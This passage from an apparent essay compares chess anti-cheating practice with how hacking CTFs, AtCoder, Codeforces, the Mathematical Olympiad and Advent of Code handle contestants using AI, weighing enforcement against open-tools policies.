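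Four such results by one team would give a combined z-score of 5.1, which passes FIDE's threshold, but only if the four times were independent, and they are not, because a strong team is fast at everything. Chess analysts account for this with the player's rating, and they can also check their model against games played before engines were strong enough to help. Hacking puzzles are new each time, so the organisers would have to time supervised testers on every one.

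Organisers can ask for more evidence. RITSEC's requests for explanations worked because honest teams described their solutions enthusiastically and had opinions about the puzzle, while most of the others sent polished text that nobody seemed to have thought about. But a model can also write an explanation, whereas a chess player's moves are the performance itself. A better record would show the work as it happens. Debono suggests live contests without AI in which players share their screens and the fastest wins. Such contests could give organisers evidence closer to what chess has, but they would need monitoring like Chess.com's Proctor, which raises the same privacy objections.

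### Changing teams

Chess ratings and bans apply to individuals, but CTFtime ranks teams, which can change members between events or merge for a big one. Organisers therefore have no stable rating from which to estimate how fast a team should be. RITSEC and BYUCTF also removed whole teams for what one member did, whereas after the 2010 Olympiad FIDE punished Feller and his two accomplices but not the rest of the French team.

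Hacking organisers could remove much of this difference by registering each member, recording who found each flag, and removing only the cheater's points. They could also hold individual contests and rate the players, as programming sites do. But many people play these contests because they like working in a team, and the ideas teammates share don't belong to any one account. Although an individual rating would therefore describe team players badly, investigators could compare a suspicious performance with it.

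### Supervised rooms

Chess can be played without computers, but players in a hacking contest need their own, with their preferred tools and usually internet access. Searching them for phones is of little use when a permitted laptop can run a model. Organisers can block AI services on the venue's network, but *CTFs and AI* points out that players can get around this with a mobile connection. Supplying locked computers would work better, though players like their own set-ups.

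Cost is a bigger obstacle to supervised contests than technology. LakeCTF brought 80 people to one building, while RITSEC's online contest had about 800 teams. A student club could not afford to fly that many teams to a supervised hall every year. Hybrid chess avoids this problem by spreading online players over several supervised venues. Universities already host many hacking teams and could do the same, with staff from another club watching each room. This would exclude people who live far from any host, including some of the beginners whom open online contests serve best.

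So supervision can carry over for finals, for selecting national teams and for contests between universities, but not for the open online contests most people play. Online chess is unsupervised too, but cheating does less damage there because it pairs players for individual games. If one chess player in 50 cheats, an honest player meets a cheat in about one game in 50. In a hacking contest with 800 teams, the same share would be 16 cheating teams, which could fill the entire top ten because all the teams are on one scoreboard. Smaller leagues of teams of similar strength would limit the damage, but a new team with an AI agent could keep winning the lowest league until the organisers promoted it.

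### Attitudes to tools

Chess players accepted the engine ban easily because the rules already forbade taking advice or consulting notes during a game. Hackers have generally admired people who found a clever tool or an unintended way to the flag. LakeCTF's organisers sympathise with this attitude but argue that it can't survive AI. Many players disagree, and the appeals at RITSEC suggest that some didn't expect such a rule.

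Customs can change, so this difference isn't fixed either. But a ban needs a line that players can see. In chess the line is clear, because a player may not consult any engine about the game. RITSEC let people ask AI general questions but not give it the challenge, a sensible distinction that is hard to check. Several of RITSEC's critics complained about this kind of vagueness. LakeCTF's total ban is closer to chess's, though even it needed an exception for translation. Banning AI in every contest would suit hacking less well than chess, because employers recruit from hacking contests for jobs that involve AI.

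### Puzzles that agents use up

Chess tournaments can keep using the same game because two players who start from the usual position can still reach one that nobody has seen before. Engines can therefore help people study chess without exhausting it.

Someone has to write each hacking puzzle. People learn from it while it is hard, and when a solution appears it becomes practice material. An agent that solves it in minutes spoils it for the contest, but it could then teach a beginner, as an engine does in chess, so training need not suffer. Even so, a puzzle with one secret answer has much less to offer once somebody has found that answer.

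Debono proposes scoring teams on how their solutions perform against each other, rather than on whether they solved a puzzle, and OtterSec's fund is meant to support the same change. In June 2026 he ran a challenge built around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the program and its network messages worked, then write cheats and bots to beat other teams' players. They could use AI. Debono reports that the scores reflected each team's effort, that every team took a different approach, and that the players discussed their approaches afterwards. He also found that teams spent time on tactics that had little to do with the underlying security problem, and he doesn't know how to adapt the idea to cryptography or web hacking.

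Adding opponents to a contest gives it some of chess's ability to renew itself, but existing formats with opponents have other problems. In attack-defence contests, Debono writes, preparation and scoring details can matter more than who finds the best attack, and AI can speed up much of that preparation. In contests that add up points over many rounds, a team that finds a better solution late may be unable to catch up.

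His judgement that the new format measured effort well is also based on one trial of a format he designed himself. Chess already scores players against each other, but in correspondence chess that didn't preserve the human contribution once engines became strong enough. Using a new game each time might preserve it for longer, because the teams have to discover what matters in each game.

### AtCoder's heuristic contests

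AtCoder, a Japanese site for programming contests, has already tested something like comparative scoring. In its heuristic contests, competitors write a program for a problem with no known perfect answer, such as finding an efficient schedule, and a better solution scores more. This keeps competitors from all getting the same full score, which can happen when answers are either right or wrong.

In the 2025 heuristic final in Tokyo, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model after ten hours. The model finished ahead of every other finalist. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives their scores as about 1.81 trillion and 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. Dębiak had once worked at OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). In a later heuristic contest, an agent from Sakana AI finished ahead of all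 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing. The scoring still ranked the entrants, but skill at programming by hand no longer decided who came first.

In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, AtCoder took a positive view of AI in heuristic contests and objected only to programs that automatically generated and selected large numbers of solutions. By July 2026 that distinction no longer worked. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services now ran the code, checked the result and improved the code again without being told to, so a competitor could break the rule by asking a normal question.

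AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) then banned AI from the shorter heuristic contests from 29 August, except for translation and approved code-completion features. AtCoder said that the old rules could no longer ensure that people's own reasoning affected their results, and that people who paid for better models had an advantage. For longer contests, it plans a human-only division and a division that assumes everyone uses AI.

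This shows a weakness in the partial limits that some hacking organisers favour. A rule that depends on how much the AI does can fail when the AI product changes, even if players behave as before. AtCoder's exception for code completion may fail in the same way. AtCoder expects writing long programs without AI to become unusual, and it does not want to tighten the rules each time models improve.

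AtCoder's longer-term idea is to give entrants one official AI with a fixed amount of credit and forbid all others. This would come close to a fair test of the open-tools view, though AtCoder would still have to stop people from secretly using a second model. Equal tools also wouldn't guarantee that human skill affects the results. If the official model solved the whole problem from the first prompt, most entrants would submit similar answers.

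### Algorithm contests and online bans

Most programming contests set algorithm problems instead, which have right answers. Competitors write a program, and the site runs it on hidden tests. Codeforces, one of the largest sites, banned AI from solving problems in its rated rounds in September 2024. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, said contestants could use AI for translation and minor code suggestions, but could not ask a model for the solution or for help with a rejected answer. He said the site would keep treating two contestants' matching code as evidence of cheating. Commenters asked what would happen if a model wrote different code for each person.

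MikeMirzayanov replied that the site also couldn't tell whether an account belonged to one person or a whole team, and that nobody could strictly enforce every rule online. The contests had always depended on most people behaving honestly. *Goodbye 2025* (ink65536, 2026) reports that a contestant's rank in a later round improved from 3,141 to 3,017 after the site removed other entrants. That means 124 removals, or about 4% of the people ranked above the contestant. The post blames AI for all of them, but the change in rank doesn't show that, and the figure excludes cheats who weren't caught.

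Codeforces keeps each contestant's code and rates individuals over many rounds, which gives it two advantages over the organiser of a hacking contest. Neither is as useful for detecting cheating as a record of chess moves, because a contestant can take an idea from a model and write the program alone. The 4% is not directly comparable with BYUCTF's 87%, which covers only the very top of a scoreboard and includes teams banned because of one member. The experience of Codeforces suggests that an online contest can ban AI and stay busy for at least a couple of years, but not that the ban keeps the results clean.

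In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), AtCoder exempted its hardest contests from its AI restrictions because it planned to give them only problems that models couldn't solve. Less than a year later, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the restrictions to those contests and banned code completion in all three kinds of algorithm contest. AtCoder appealed to competitors' integrity and warned that it might exclude groups of rule-breakers or take legal action.

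At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, OpenAI's system entered an exhibition against the finalists in the algorithm division and solved all five problems for 8,300 points. The best human finalist scored 4,300, and no human solved two of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system took about three hours to solve one problem and solved another even later. The human competition continued alongside the exhibition, with its own rankings. That supports the human-interest view for a supervised final, where everyone can see who is competing, but it doesn't help a site decide whether an online contestant at home is a person working alone.

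### A supervised exam and a missing leaderboard

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the closest parallel to classical chess. School students write proofs for six problems by hand over two days in a supervised hall, without computers. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's problems, AFP reported. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to NDTV. The students competed for medals under the same conditions as before, so a medal still shows what its holder can do without help.

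The Olympiad also sets new problems each year, so a contest can survive even if its puzzles can be used only once. AI may be able to solve the problems, as long as they are the right difficulty for people and contestants have to solve them unaided in a room. Hacking contests could run their finals this way, though their players need computers and the Olympiad's do not. The Olympiad is a small event for selected students, so its success does not show what would happen to the open contests from which most hackers learn.

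Advent of Code, by contrast, dropped its global leaderboard before the 2025 edition. Its creator, Eric Wastl, publishes programming puzzles every December that anyone can solve at home, and for ten years the leaderboard rewarded the 100 fastest solvers of each puzzle. Wastl explained that it had become a source of stress for him and for many users, and that some people took it far too seriously. He had also been asking people not to use AI to get onto it, but given his stated reasons, AI was only part of the background to the change.

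Advent of Code no longer has a global leaderboard, so someone who uses AI to finish a puzzle doesn't push anyone else down the list. Private leaderboards still let friends or colleagues compare themselves with people they trust. *CTFs and AI* reports that some organisers of hacking contests also planned to try running them without a ranking. But without one, beginners lose the public ladder that Kabir describes on kabir.au. A list that shows people only their own progress would replace part of that ladder, but it would not help them get noticed by a better team.

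### Which lessons carry over

The enforcement view is more convincing for contests that award prizes, titles or places in a final. Organisers can gather competitors in one place under one rule, as they do in chess, the Mathematical Olympiad and the LakeCTF final. That rule should be as close to a total ban as the contest can manage, since AtCoder's partial ban stopped working when chat services changed. Hacking contests should also copy chess by giving accused players an independent appeal, because the teams at RITSEC could appeal only to the people who had disqualified them.

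Kabir is mostly right that rules against AI fail in open online contests, although RITSEC is a partial exception. Its organisers removed many teams and got a scoreboard that could separate the remaining ones. But they needed people to study the leading teams all weekend, and could check only a fraction of the field. The challenge lead doubted that the same signs of AI use would work even six months later and did not recommend the policy for most events.

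The open-tools view is more convincing where nobody expects the result to measure unaided skill. At iCTF (2026), a student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 16 of the 39 challenges for high-school teams were designed around AI agents. Teams in the undergraduate division submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 wrong ones, so they or their agents guessed a lot. A person who directs an agent well may still save time. For one puzzle that Apvrille and Cauquil describe, players reported that AI took 30 to 45 minutes alone and 15 to 20 with their guidance. Someone without AI needed three to four hours.

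Those are a few players' reports about one puzzle, not a controlled comparison, and one player said that the model had solved it without help. Correspondence chess shows that the advantage from human guidance can disappear, so AI-assisted contests also need an agent competing alone for comparison. When teams stop beating that agent, the contest has become a test of software and spending.

The hardest case is still the open online contest that both ranks everyone and teaches beginners. Chess doesn't have a good answer to it, because online chess uses pairing to limit the harm from cheats but doesn't eliminate them. Hacking organisers can separate the two purposes by letting anyone practise online with little at stake and holding supervised contests when rankings matter. Beginners would lose part of the old route from an anonymous online account to a respected team, unless enough universities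 and local clubs opened their rooms to non-members.
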